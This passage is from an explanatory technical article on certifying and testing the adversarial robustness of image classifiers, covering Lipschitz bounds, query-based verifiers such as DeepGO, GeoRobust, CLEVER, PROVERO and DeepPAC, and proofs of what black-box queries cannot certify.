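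Under the L2 distance, the same multiplication gives √2·√2 = 2, which is exact. The first layer lengthens every vector by √2, including those in the direction that affects the last layer most. In most trained networks, each layer stretches some directions far more than others, and the most-stretched directions rarely line up between layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that on an ordinarily trained network, the product was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find. Using one constant for all inputs instead of a local one for each image added only another 13%.

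### Networks with a built-in bound

Designers can avoid this looseness by building a network from layers that never lengthen a vector. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, have an L2 constant of 1. ReLU also has an L2 constant of 1, so a stack of such layers has a constant of at most 1, whatever its depth.

The training method has to keep the weight matrices orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the training loss makes them only approximately orthogonal, so the constant is only approximately 1. A safer method computes each weight matrix from free parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For example, subtracting a square matrix's transpose from it and taking the matrix exponential of the difference produces an orthogonal matrix for any starting values. Alternatively, the optimiser can stay within the set of orthogonal matrices at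 every step.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used such an optimiser to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, were an obstacle. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some features by one pixel and mixes the results with orthogonal matrices. It also replaces ReLU with the absolute value on part of the features, because ReLU sets every negative value to zero, which shrinks differences that the bound would allow. Attention, the central mechanism of transformers, is harder to adapt because it multiplies parts of the input by each other and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer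 with certificates at comparable radii.

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still give nearly equal scores to different classes, which leaves its certificates too weak to be useful. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins as well. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·L·ε to the score of every wrong class during training, so the correct class's score must exceed the others by the margin that a certificate at ε requires. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training for certification made the global bound several orders of magnitude smaller than on standard networks.

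The table shows Hu and colleagues' results for L2 radii. "Extra data" means that the training set also included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Data | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
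| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, extra data | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On ImageNet, LipNeXt reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%.

The CIFAR-10 network with extra data is almost as accurate on ordinary images as the most robust model on RobustBench, so a built-in bound no longer has to reduce accuracy much on that dataset. But the radii are small. At 36/255, an attacker can change a single colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each. Further progress may also need a great deal of data, since Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

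Anyone who can read the scores can use these certificates without seeing the weights, but has to trust whoever supplied the constant L. If L is too small, perhaps because of numerical errors, every certified radius is too large.

### DeepGO: searching with scores and a constant

When the verifier has a trusted sensitivity bound, extra queries can improve the certificate, as they did in the grid search. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) introduced DeepGO, which uses the scores from earlier queries to choose where to query next.

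Suppose the two-input network receives (0.4, 1), and an attacker may move x2 anywhere between −1 and 1. The margin is 0.9 at both ends of this range and changes by at most 1 per unit of x2, so it could fall as low as −0.1 at the midpoint. DeepGO queries the midpoint, (0.4, 0), and finds a margin of 0.3. Between the midpoint and either end, the margin can now fall no lower than (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − 1/2 = 0.1. Three queries are therefore enough to prove that the label is A across the whole range. More queries would raise the lower bound towards the true minimum of 0.3.

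The queried scores and the Lipschitz constant define a sawtooth curve that lies below the true function. DeepGO queries the network at the lowest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two higher ones. It stops when the lowest tooth is close enough to the lowest score it has seen.

For several dimensions, DeepGO nests these searches. Each step of the search over the first dimension requires a search over the second, and so on. If every search took ten steps, two dimensions would take 100 queries and eight would take 100 million. The size of the network affects only the time each query takes, but searching over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image is infeasible.

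Ruan and colleagues tested DeepGO on seven networks trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and let eight chosen pixels take any value from black to white. For an image of a zero, one network's confidence in the correct label started at 99.95% and could fall to 74.36%, so no other class could overtake it, even allowing for the search's error tolerance of five percentage points. For an image of a nine, changing eight pixels could lower another network's confidence in the correct label to 1.8% and change the label to eight.

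These guarantees require a valid constant. Ruan and colleagues show how to derive one from the weights, but they also describe a faster way to estimate it, which multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring queries by a factor above 1. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same rule. Ruan and colleagues argue that the search still converges because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but the search may stop long before the estimate is that large.

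The two-input network gives an example if we start from (0.2, 1) and again let x2 vary between −1 and 1. The margin is 0.7 at both ends, so a verifier that applied the rule to these two queries would measure a slope of 0 and estimate a constant of 0, whatever factor it multiplied by. It would wrongly conclude that the margin is 0.7 everywhere and declare the line safe. At (0.2, 0), the margin is −0.1 and the label is B. With the correct constant of 1, the margin could be as low as −0.3 at the midpoint, so DeepGO would query there and find the adversarial example.

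### GeoRobust: rotating, scaling and shifting a picture

Searches like this suit geometric changes because four numbers (an angle, a scaling factor and two shifts) are enough to describe them for an image of any size. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built GeoRobust to find the combination of these values that lowers the margin most.

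GeoRobust treats the permitted angles, scales and shifts as a box. It queries the centre, divides the box into thirds along each dimension, and queries the centres of the new boxes. It doesn't know the Lipschitz constant, so it next divides the boxes that could contain the lowest margin under some value of the constant. A large constant favours large, barely explored boxes, while a small one favours small boxes around low margins already found. The search always divides at least one of the largest boxes, so it eventually divides every box and converges to the true minimum.

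However, convergence can be slow. After T rounds, the lowest margin found is less than K·(T + 1)^(−1/n) above the true minimum, where n is the number of dimensions and K is the true constant. If K were 10, getting within 0.1 of the minimum could take 100 rounds for rotation alone but 100 million for all four dimensions. A user who doesn't know K also can't tell how close the search is to the minimum.

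GeoRobust therefore estimates a lower bound by taking the lowest margin found and subtracting the steepest measured slope multiplied by a measure of the size of the box around that point. Wang and colleagues call an image verified when this estimate is positive. That is not a proof, because the margin may fall more steeply between queries than any measured slope, and the true minimum may lie in a different box.

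The estimates agree well with dense grid searches. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10 degrees, GeoRobust counted 74.8% as verified, the same share as a grid search. TSS, a method based on randomized smoothing, certified 70.6%. A grid search can also miss failures between its points, so matching it does not make GeoRobust's higher figure a better certificate. GeoRobust was much faster, taking about 4.5 seconds per ImageNet image with all four dimensions, compared with about 20 minutes for TSS with one.

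Its speed allowed Wang and colleagues to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers on 20-degree rotations combined with 10% scaling and shifts of about 22 pixels. The worst combinations found cut the accuracy of ResNet34 from 64.4% to 10.6%. The most robust network, a large vision transformer called BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. Each of these failures is an actual counterexample. The accuracies estimated from the lower bounds were 9.0% for ResNet34 and 58.2% for BEiT.

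### CLEVER: estimating the constant from gradients

Gradients show directly how steep the margin is at a point. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use them to compute CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example. If L is the steepest slope of the margin within a distance R of the image, the smaller of g/L and R is a valid certificate, but CLEVER uses an estimate in place of L.

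To estimate L, CLEVER picks 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the gradient of the margin at each, and records the largest gradient size. It repeats this 500 times, then fits the 500 recorded values with a reverse Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for maxima that have an upper limit. The fitted upper limit is its estimate. At (1, 0) in the two-input network, with R = 1 and the L∞ distance, every sampled gradient has a size of 2, so CLEVER gives 0.75, which is correct.

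On real networks, the estimate of L can be too low, which makes the score too high. An attack reveals this when it finds an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score. In L2 tests with the C&W attack, this happened for up to 25% of the ImageNet images tested on Inception-v3, but for at most 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues note that the differences between the score and the attack's distance on Inception-v3 were fairly small. The true error rates may be higher, because an attack can fail to find adversarial examples that exist within the score.

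Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and showed how to make the error as large as CLEVER allows. Suppose a network first rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. The rounded value stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and CLEVER estimates that the network's scores never change. If we add this rounding step to the two-input network and set R to 5, the CLEVER score at (1, 0) rises from 0.75 to 5, although the nearest adversarial example has barely moved. CLEVER's theory requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which rounding lacks. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp makes the constant finite, but random points will still almost never land on a ramp.

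Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input, and who can therefore compute gradients as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. Weng and colleagues tested this with 100 images on DenseNet, an ImageNet classifier. For randomly chosen wrong classes, the average score was 0.356 without rounding and 0.262 with it, so rounding no longer inflated the score.

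This answers the objection for a designer who knows about the rounding step, but a grey-box verifier that receives only gradients may have no way of knowing the step exists. The reply also does not address Goodfellow's more basic point that no finite sample of gradients shows how steep the margin is elsewhere.

A gradient can support a proof if the verifier also has a trusted limit on how fast the gradient changes. The reply derives such a certificate for smooth networks. Let b be the length of the gradient at the image, and let a be a limit on the margin's curvature. Under the L2 distance, the margin at distance ε is then at least

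g − b·ε − ½·a·ε².

With g = 1.5, b = 2 and a = 1, this is positive up to about 0.65. But Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling too, so their second-order version of CLEVER still gives only an estimate.

### Estimating how often random changes cause an error

Gradients can also be used to estimate the probability that a random change alters the label. Failures are often so rare that plain random sampling would need an impractical number of samples, as *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) explains. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021), Tit, Furon and Rousset instead use importance splitting. This method keeps the samples closest to failure, generates new ones from them and repeats, reaching a very rare event through a series of more common ones. The network passes if the estimated failure probability is below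 a chosen level. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), the same researchers note that earlier methods ignored gradients, and they use gradients to make the estimate more efficient.

Even an exact probability would not settle whether an adversarial example exists. In the two-input network, a uniformly random point in the square around (1, 0) is labelled B about 1.1% of the time when ε = 0.8 and about 0.02% of the time when ε = 0.751. A test that tolerated one failure in a thousand would pass the network at ε = 0.751, although an attacker who knows where the B points are can change the label every time.

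### Coverage-guided testing

Testers can use activations to find parts of a network that their tests have not exercised. Software testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, and coverage-guided testing applies the same idea to neurons. The simplest measure of coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated. The tester alters existing inputs, keeps those that activate neurons not yet covered, and checks whether any of them changes the label unexpectedly. Stricter measures count combinations of active neurons, or divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach.

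High coverage is not evidence of robustness. In the two-input network, the input (1, 0) activates both ReLUs, so it achieves full neuron coverage by itself. Covering every combination of active ReLUs is stricter but still not enough. In the square around (1, 0) with ε = 0.8, either both ReLUs are active or exactly one is, which gives three combinations. The inputs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.5, −0.7) cover all three, and the network labels each input A. These tests miss the adversarial example at (0.2, 0), which has the same active ReLUs as (1, 0). A verifier with the weights would find it by minimising the margin over every input that shares that combination, whereas a coverage test tries only one such input.

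## What can never be certified from queries alone?

No matter how many queries a black-box verifier makes, another network could give the same outputs at every queried point and still have an adversarial example elsewhere in the ball. To prove robustness, the verifier therefore also needs to know something about the classifier or the possible inputs. Queries can still disprove robustness, because a single counterexample within the certified radius falsifies a certificate (*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, 2026).

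### A bump between the queries

The two-input network is robust at (1, 0) for ε = 0.7. Suppose a verifier makes 99 queries in the square around (1, 0), whose sides are 1.4 long. If we divide this square into 100 smaller ones, at least one contains no query. We can change the label in the middle of that small square without affecting any of the 99 answers.

A few extra ReLUs are enough to do this. The construction comes from Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. For a single input t, the function

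h(t) = M·ReLU(t − c + 1/M) − 2M·ReLU(t − c)

is 0 up to c − 1/M, rises to 1 at c and then falls, reaching 0 again at c + 1/M and becoming negative beyond it. Using one such function for each input, centred at c1 and c2, we define

bump(x1, x2) = ReLU(h1(x1) + h2(x2) − 1).

The bump equals 1 at (c1, c2). Neither h1 nor h2 exceeds 1, so their sum exceeds 1 only where both are positive. The bump is therefore exactly 0 outside a square of half-width 1/M. With M = 20, this half-width is 0.05, so the bump fits inside the empty small square, which has a half-width of 0.07. The margin never exceeds 2.9 in the large square, so adding three times the bump to B's score changes the label at the bump's centre to B.

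Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help the verifier. We can run it on the original network, note its queries and place the bump away from them. On the altered network, the verifier will get the same answers and so make the same queries. If it chooses queries at random, we can place a narrower bump at random in one of 10,000 squares, and 99 queries will find it less than 1% of the time. Seeing scores or gradients instead of labels doesn't help either, because the bump is zero everywhere near the queried points.

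In two dimensions, many queries leave only small gaps. For an image with 3,072 values, halving the range of every value divides the ball into 2^3072 boxes. Almost all of them will contain no query, so the bump can be half as wide as the ball.

This is a worst-case argument, and Berner and colleagues leave open how typical such functions are. They did find large local errors in practice. A network they trained on 1,000 samples of a one-dimensional function had an average error of 0.0028 but a maximum error of 0.19.

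### Assumptions that rule out the bump

Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so there are only finitely many images, and a bump that lies between them is harmless. A verifier that queried every image in the ball could prove robustness there without knowing anything else about the classifier. But there are too many images to query. In an L∞ ball of radius 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 levels, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3072 variants, a number with 3,780 digits. Even at a radius of 1/255, there are up to 3^3072 variants. The standard L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains all the variants in this smaller L∞ ball, because changing every value by one step moves the image by only 0.22.

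The verifier can't safely skip any image the attacker could produce, because a bump narrower than one brightness step, built from 6,145 ReLUs, can change one image's label without changing any other image's scores. Exhaustive search is realistic only if the attacker can change very few values. If any one colour value can change freely, there are 783,360 variants, and checking them all takes less than a second at a million queries per second. With two values the search takes about three and a half days, and with three about 2,500 years.

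Knowing what kind of function the classifier computes can help much more. For example, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable exactly if its degree is below m. But for neural networks, knowing the architecture and a limit on the weights is not enough in practice. Berner and colleagues studied networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 neurons, and no weight larger than 2. They proved that any method that can reconstruct every such network to within 1/1024 at all inputs needs about 10^160 samples or more, even if it chooses them adaptively or at random. This result is about reconstruction rather than verification, but they proved it by comparing a network with the same network plus a bump. A verifier has to make the same comparison if the bump is high enough to change the label.

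A trusted Lipschitz constant L for the margin rules out narrow bumps, so a single query with margin g certifies a radius of g/L. Larger radii can take far more queries. If every query returns the same margin g, doubling the certified radius under the L∞ distance means covering a box twice as wide with boxes of the original size. This takes 4 queries for a network with two input values but 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

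Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, describe the same contrast for finding a function's maximum. If the function is constant, any query finds the maximum, but certifying it to within an error e takes about (L/e)^d queries in d dimensions, because a bump could be hidden anywhere. They also prove that certification takes fewer queries when most of the function's values are far from the maximum. The corresponding case in robustness verification is a margin that is close to its minimum in only a small part of the ball.

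Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's builder can also hide weaknesses that no efficient tester could find through queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses such assumptions for one of its results, but cautions that its bounds concern worst-case models, not typical trained ones. A verifier can avoid these limits by making a weaker claim, such as that random changes rarely alter the label, or by certifying a smoothed version of the classifier instead.

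### A formal definition

The hospital in the earlier example wants to know how robust a supplier's classifier is on its patients' images. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study this situation in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. Their verifier, which they call a certifier, has black-box access with labels, modelled as a label oracle. It doesn't know the classifier, but it knows a class of functions that includes the classifier, such as all classifiers with straight-line boundaries. It also receives a random sample of inputs from the user's data.

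The certifier has to estimate the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy. A class of functions is certifiable if some procedure estimates the robust error to within α, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in the class and every data distribution. The sample size and the number of queries may depend only on α and δ.

The certifier uses the sample to turn answers about single inputs into an estimate for the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 738 inputs are enough to estimate a proportion to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But the certifier still has to find out whether the ball around each input contains an adversarial example, and more data doesn't help with that. The formal definition provides the inputs without their correct labels, but the proofs need those labels because they also involve checking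 whether each input is misclassified.

### Diamonds and discs

Suppose the certifier knows that the classifier is a half-plane, meaning that a straight line separates its two labels. Under the L1 distance, if all four corners of the diamond around an input have the same label, they lie on the same side of the line, and so does the rest of the diamond. If two corners have different labels, at least one differs from the centre and is an adversarial example. Four queries per input therefore show whether the diamond contains an adversarial example, and 738 inputs take 2,952 queries.

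An L1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, so the same check on a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images would take 6,144 queries per input. An L∞ ball has 2^d corners, which is far too many to query.

Ashtiani and colleagues proved that half-planes are not certifiable under the L2 distance, where the ball is a disc. Their proof puts the whole distribution on a single input, so the certifier only has to determine whether the line crosses one disc. Each query reveals only which side of the line a point is on, and we can always answer so that a whole range of lines that just touch the disc stays consistent with every answer so far. When the certifier stops, we take a line from inside this range. We can move it slightly inwards, so that it crosses the disc, or slightly outwards, so that it misses, without contradicting any answer. The certifier's conclusion is therefore wrong for one of the two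 moved lines.

The published proof covers only deterministic certifiers and leaves randomized ones to future work. The result seems to extend to them if we choose the direction of the line at random, because the chance that any of a fixed number of queries falls between the two moved lines shrinks to zero as the lines get closer together.

### Allowing a tolerance

The impossibility result for discs depends on lines that almost touch a disc's edge, and few users would care whether such a line actually touches it. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore introduced a tolerance γ, which allows the certifier's estimate to fall anywhere between the robust error at radius 1 and the robust error at radius 1 + γ, give or take α. If an input's nearest adversarial example is at a distance between 1 and 1 + γ, the certifier may count the input as either robust or not robust.

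This tolerance makes half-planes certifiable. The certifier queries the k corners of a regular polygon inscribed in the circle of radius 1 + γ, with k large enough that the polygon contains the disc of radius 1. If all the corners have the same label, so does the whole polygon, including the disc. Otherwise, one of the corners is an adversarial example within 1 + γ. The polygon contains the disc if (1 + γ)·cos(π/k) ≥ 1, so the required k grows in proportion to 1/√γ. A tolerance of 10% takes 8 queries per input, 1% takes 23, and 0.01% takes 223.

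These numbers are only upper bounds, and a certifier can use far fewer queries by adapting them to locate the line. It first queries the corners of a square of side length 4 around the input. If the network gives all four corners the same label, the line misses the square. Otherwise, the line crosses two of the sides, and the certifier can find each crossing by bisection. For a tolerance of 0.01%, this takes at most 36 queries instead of 223. This method works only because the certifier knows that the boundary is a straight line.

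Tolerance doesn't make every simple class certifiable. One example is the class of classifiers that label a single point p, anywhere in the plane, as 1 and every other point as 0. After any finite number of queries that all return 0, p could still lie inside the smaller disc or outside the larger one. This class has a VC dimension of 1, meaning that the largest set of inputs it can label in every possible way has size 1. A class is learnable from a limited amount of data exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3 but are certifiable with tolerance, so a low VC dimension doesn't make a class easier to certify.

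Later work applied tolerance to learning, where it reduces the amount of training data needed. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, compare a learner's robust error at radius r with the best that any classifier in the class achieves at radius (1 + γ)r. They justify this comparison by arguing that users rarely know exactly which radius matters. The number of samples their method needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the best known general bounds without tolerance can grow exponentially with it. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives a related bound for any distance measure, without the earlier result's assumption about the geometry of balls.

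Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, obtain a similar saving with a simpler method. It trains a classifier to be robust at the larger radius, then replaces each prediction with the majority label in a small ball around the input. The resulting classifier may fall outside the original class. They proved that for some classes of VC dimension 1, no learner that must return a member of the class can succeed, even with tolerance. None of these papers on learning reduces the number of queries needed to certify an existing classifier.

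### Witness sets

The four corners of the diamond are a witness set, a set of points whose labels, for any classifier in the class, determine whether an input has an adversarial example. If every input has a witness set of at most k points, a certifier can check each input in its sample by querying those points. This takes at most k queries per input, or k + 1 if it also queries the input itself.

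Ashtiani and colleagues give a sufficient condition for finite witness sets to exist. Each classifier in the class that uses label 1 somewhere in the ball around an input assigns it to a nonempty region of the ball. Such a region is minimal if no other classifier's nonempty region lies strictly inside it. If there are only finitely many minimal regions, one point can be chosen from each. Any classifier that uses label 1 in the ball has a region that contains a minimal one, so it gives label 1 to at least one of the chosen points. If the same condition holds for label 0, the chosen points for both labels, together with the input, form a witness set.

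For half-planes and a diamond, the minimal regions are the four corners. For a disc, every point on the edge is a minimal region, because a line can touch the disc only there. The condition therefore fails for the disc. It also fails for the single-point classifiers, since each possible p is a minimal region.

The proof also assumes that every region contains a minimal one, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. Suppose each classifier gives label 1 to the numbers strictly between 0 and t, for some t of at most 1/2, and the class also includes a classifier that never uses label 1. No region is minimal, because t can always be smaller. The number of minimal regions is therefore zero, which is finite, so the theorem as stated would apply at the input 0. But any finite set of queries misses the regions with small enough t.

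### How many queries an attacker needs

An attacker has to find an adversarial example, while a certifier only has to determine whether one exists. Ashtiani and colleagues define a perfect attacker as one that finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. When such an attacker finds nothing, the input is robust, so the attacker also works as a certifier. If it chooses all its queries in advance, those queries form a witness set. Therefore, no perfect attacker with a limited query budget exists for half-planes under the L2 distance, or for the single-point classifiers.

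Ashtiani and colleagues also connect perfect attackers to learning. Suppose a perfect attacker needs only a fixed number of queries per input, all within the perturbation sets. A learner can then add these query points to its training data. If two classifiers in the class agree on all the training inputs and query points, the attacker behaves identically on both, so they are equally robust on the training inputs. The learner therefore has to fit only finitely many points instead of whole perturbation sets. For classes that meet a further technical condition, and when some classifier in the class has zero robust error, Ashtiani and colleagues proved that robust learning needs little more data than ordinary learning. They conclude that where robust learning is hard, finding adversarial examples must be hard too, but this goes further than the theorem, which doesn't cover attackers that succeed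 on only some of the vulnerable inputs.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study a more realistic attacker than one who knows the classifier completely. To succeed, their attacker usually has to cause only half as many errors as the fully informed one. It has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the training method, but not the training data. After querying the classifier, it must choose a single attack plan that specifies how to perturb every input.

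Counting the possible sets of answers gives a general lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can receive at most 2^q different sets of answers, so it can choose among at most 2^q plans. Suppose each plan works against at most one in a million of the classifiers that training could produce. To succeed with probability 0.99, the attacker then needs 2^q to be at least 990,000, which requires at least 20 queries.

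The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on the training method. Głuch and Urbanke consider two classes of points on two parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, has a boundary with many independent local details. An attacker who wants to cause nearly as many errors as possible against it needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training points. If the boundary is a straight line, Głuch and Urbanke expect two bisections to be enough, however large the training set is.

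They also studied networks that use squaring in place of ReLU, trained to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. For a simplified model of the errors these networks make, they proved that an attacker needs on the order of d queries. The actual boundary is an ellipsoid with about d² parameters, so they suspect that around d² queries would be enough. In 500 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that is between 500 and 250,000 queries, which is often feasible for an attacker.

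A certifier cannot use a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs as a guarantee of robustness. The bound assumes that adversarial examples may exist and limits only how quickly an attacker without the weights or the training data can find them.

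## What does random sampling establish about a black-box model?

Queries alone can show that adversarial examples make up only a small share of a perturbation set, but they can't prove that the set contains none. The verifier picks a probability distribution over the set, usually the uniform one, draws points from it and checks their labels. The results can then support the claim, with confidence 1 − δ, that the share of points with a changed label under that distribution is below θ. This claim, which researchers call probabilistic robustness, is weaker than a certificate.

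### A run without errors

Let p be the true share of points whose label differs from the original. If the verifier draws n points independently, the probability that all of them keep the original label is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This is below δ whenever p is greater than

ln(1/δ) / n.

After n draws without an error, the verifier can state that p, the probability of an error on a single draw, is at most ln(1/δ)/n. If p is larger than that, the verifier will make this false statement with probability below δ. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.00046.

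The formula contains neither the number of pixels nor the size of the network, so 10,000 queries give the same bound for a small digit classifier and for a network with a billion weights. A bound can also be calculated when sampling finds errors. With one error in 10,000 draws, an exact calculation gives a bound of 0.00066, although that error proves that the classifier isn't robust in the worst-case sense.

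Each of these bounds concerns a single image. For the bounds on k images to all hold at once with confidence 1 − δ, the verifier can use δ/k for each, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). For 10,000 images with 10,000 draws each, every bound rises from 0.00046 to 0.0014. A system that received a million noisy images a day could then make up to about 1,400 errors a day on average without contradicting the bounds.

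### Rare errors are not absent errors

The two-input network has a safe radius of exactly 0.75 at (1, 0). At ε = 0.76, the points labelled B form a thin strip at the left edge of the square, where x1 is between 0.24 and 0.25 and |x2| is at most 0.5 − x1. The strip has an area of 0.0051 and the square an area of 2.31, so p is about 0.22%. A verifier that draws 100 random points misses the strip about 80% of the time, and it needs about 2,100 draws for a 99% chance of hitting it. The one-step gradient attack reaches the strip.

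If all 100 draws miss the strip, the verifier correctly reports that p is at most 4.6%. It would be wrong only if it concluded that the square contains no B.

In images, errors can be far rarer among random samples and still exist close to the input. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier changes its label when the changes to an image's 3,072 colour values add up to more than a tenth of the largest total that the L∞ ball of radius ε allows, or about 307ε. An attacker can cross that threshold by raising every value by just over ε/10, so the safe radius is ε/10. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of only 32ε, so fewer than one random point in 10^20 crosses the threshold. At a million queries per second, a verifier would take more than three million years on average to find its first error. With two colour values instead of 3,072, the same one-tenth rule would change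 the label on about 40% of random points. The classifier's boundary is flat in both cases, so the difference comes from the dimension alone.

### PROVERO: testing whether the share is below a threshold

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call p the adversarial density. Their tool, PROVERO, needs only the model's labels and independent samples. The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η. If p is between these values, either result is acceptable, so a "yes" rules out only densities above θ + η.

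Estimating p directly with a tolerance of 0.001 and δ = 0.01 would take about 55 million samples. PROVERO starts with easier tests, which use wide intervals on either side of the threshold θ and need few samples to tell them apart. It halves the intervals until a test can decide whether p is above or below θ. With θ = 0.1 and a true density p of 0.3, 4,246 samples are enough. When p is very close to θ, PROVERO no longer reduces the number of samples needed. Since each test can give a wrong answer, PROVERO divides the allowed error probability δ among all the tests it might run.

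Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks, the largest with about 50 million neurons. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, it used about 80,000 samples per MNIST image. The zero-error bound would rule out a density above 0.0011 after 4,187 error-free samples, but a network with a density of exactly 0.0001 would fail that test about a third of the time. PROVERO uses the extra samples to avoid failing such a network by chance.

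Baluta and colleagues repeat the test at different radii to find the adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which PROVERO still returns "yes" for a density of 0.001. For the two-input network with η = 0.001, the adversarial hardness would most likely fall between 0.755 and 0.759, barely above the safe radius. On the image networks, it correlated strongly with the smallest radius at which the PGD attack succeeded (average coefficient 0.86). This correlation shows that the two radii tend to rise and fall together, but one could still be many times the other.

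### DeepPAC: learning a simple model from the scores

In *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared the radii PROVERO accepted on 12 MNIST networks with those at which PGD found adversarial examples. In most cases PROVERO accepted radii above 100 of the 255 brightness steps, larger than those at which PGD had already found adversarial examples. PROVERO's answers can still be correct, since a ball can contain an adversarial example and still have a density of them below the threshold. But anyone who reads such a radius as a safe radius can be badly misled.

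DeepPAC, the proposed alternative, uses the scores. It fits a linear function (plus a constant) to the sampled margins and finds the smallest λ such that the fit is within λ of every sampled margin. It then computes the fitted function's minimum over the whole ball, which is easy for a linear function, and subtracts λ. The network passes if the result is positive.

For the two-input network at ε = 0.6, the function 2·x1 − 0.4 is within 0.1 of the margin everywhere in the square. Its lowest value is 0.4, and subtracting 0.1 gives 0.3, the exact minimum margin. DeepPAC would also detect the failure in the 3,072-value example if the classifier's score were linear, because it can extrapolate from the sampled scores to a corner that no random sample reaches.

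The fit has a statistical guarantee if it uses enough samples. For an error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, it needs at least 200 × (ln(1000) + number of unknowns). The two-input network has four unknowns (three coefficients and λ), so it needs 2,182 samples. Fitting all nine rival classes of an MNIST network together would take about 1.4 million. DeepPAC therefore fits each class separately, fixes most coefficients after 2,000 samples and uses 8,000 more to refine the largest ones.

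Even so, the fit is guaranteed only for 99% of random points, and an adversarial example may be in the other 1%. Formally, a pass from DeepPAC establishes the same kind of claim as a "yes" from PROVERO. DeepPAC is stricter because the linear trend must also stay safe at the corners. This requirement is sensible but proves nothing about the network there. In the MNIST tests, DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the lower bounds from a white-box verifier and the upper bounds from PGD.

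Li, Sun and colleagues tested DeepPAC on 50 ImageNet pictures from ten classes, with a radius of 4/255. It passed 30 pictures for one ResNet50 and 29 for another. PGD found an adversarial example for only one picture on each network, so most of the pictures that DeepPAC did not pass are undecided. They also tested a commercial image-recognition service from Baidu, which returns labels with scores. After 49,600 queries about a photograph of a dandelion, DeepPAC's fit suggested an adversarial example within 5/255. When they submitted it, the service's top label changed to "sky".

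### RoMA: extrapolating from a fitted curve

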